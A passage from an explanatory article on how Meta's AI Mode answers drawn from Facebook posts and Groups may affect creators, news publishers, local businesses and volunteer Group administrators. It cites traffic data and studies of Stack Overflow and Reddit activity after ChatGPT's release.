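Many Facebook creators also depend less on search than websites do, because most of their viewers find them through the feed. Meta's systems favour new posts there, and by July more than half of the posts Instagram recommended in its main feed were less than a day old. A three-year-old Reel about ferry times is unlikely to get much exposure that way, so appearing in an answer could be worth more to its creator than the few visits it still got from search.

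The comparison with Google fits news publishers better, since they want readers to leave Facebook for their own sites. If AI Mode summarizes a newspaper's public post, fewer people may follow the link to the article. But publishers have less Facebook traffic to lose than they once did. It had already fallen by 67% in two years, according to Chartbeat data that the Reuters Institute published in January 2025.

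### Who gains from being found

As a rough estimate from Pew's figures, a post whose click rate fell from 15% to 1% would have to appear in 15 times as many searches to get the same number of visits. A popular travel creator who already comes up in most searches for Whidbey Island can't increase their appearances that much, but a hobbyist whose Reel never appeared near the top of the old results easily could, since any visit would be a gain.

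Local businesses are in a stronger position because they can benefit without people clicking through to their pages. The Minneapolis barbecue restaurant with a play area gains if a family comes to eat, even if no one opened its Facebook page. As Jungco pointed out, businesses' pages and community discussions can both shape AI answers, so owners now have another reason to keep their details up to date. But AI Mode told Johnson the swimming pool would be closed even though the pool had posted its hours. A business can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about, and its statistics won't show the customers who stayed at home because of it.

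The benefit to Group administrators is the least obvious. They are mostly volunteers, and their work removing spam and settling arguments makes a Group's discussions more useful to AI Mode. A link in an answer might bring them new members, strangers who read one thread and leave, or nobody. Administrators who dislike this can make the Group private, but some Groups, such as one for newcomers to a city, may need readers who haven't joined.

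The larger risk for Groups is that people stop asking questions in them. This happened at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. But Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no such decline in Reddit communities on the same subjects, and suggested that social ties kept people there.

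Facebook Groups are more like Reddit in this respect, and parents who have made friends in a Group will probably keep talking to them. Groups where people ask one practical question and leave are more likely to lose those questions to AI Mode, especially as it is in the same app. That loss would eventually hurt AI Mode too, because it would have fewer new replies to draw on. For example, if parents stop asking a Group whether the pool is warm enough for a baby, nobody will post there that the boiler has failed.
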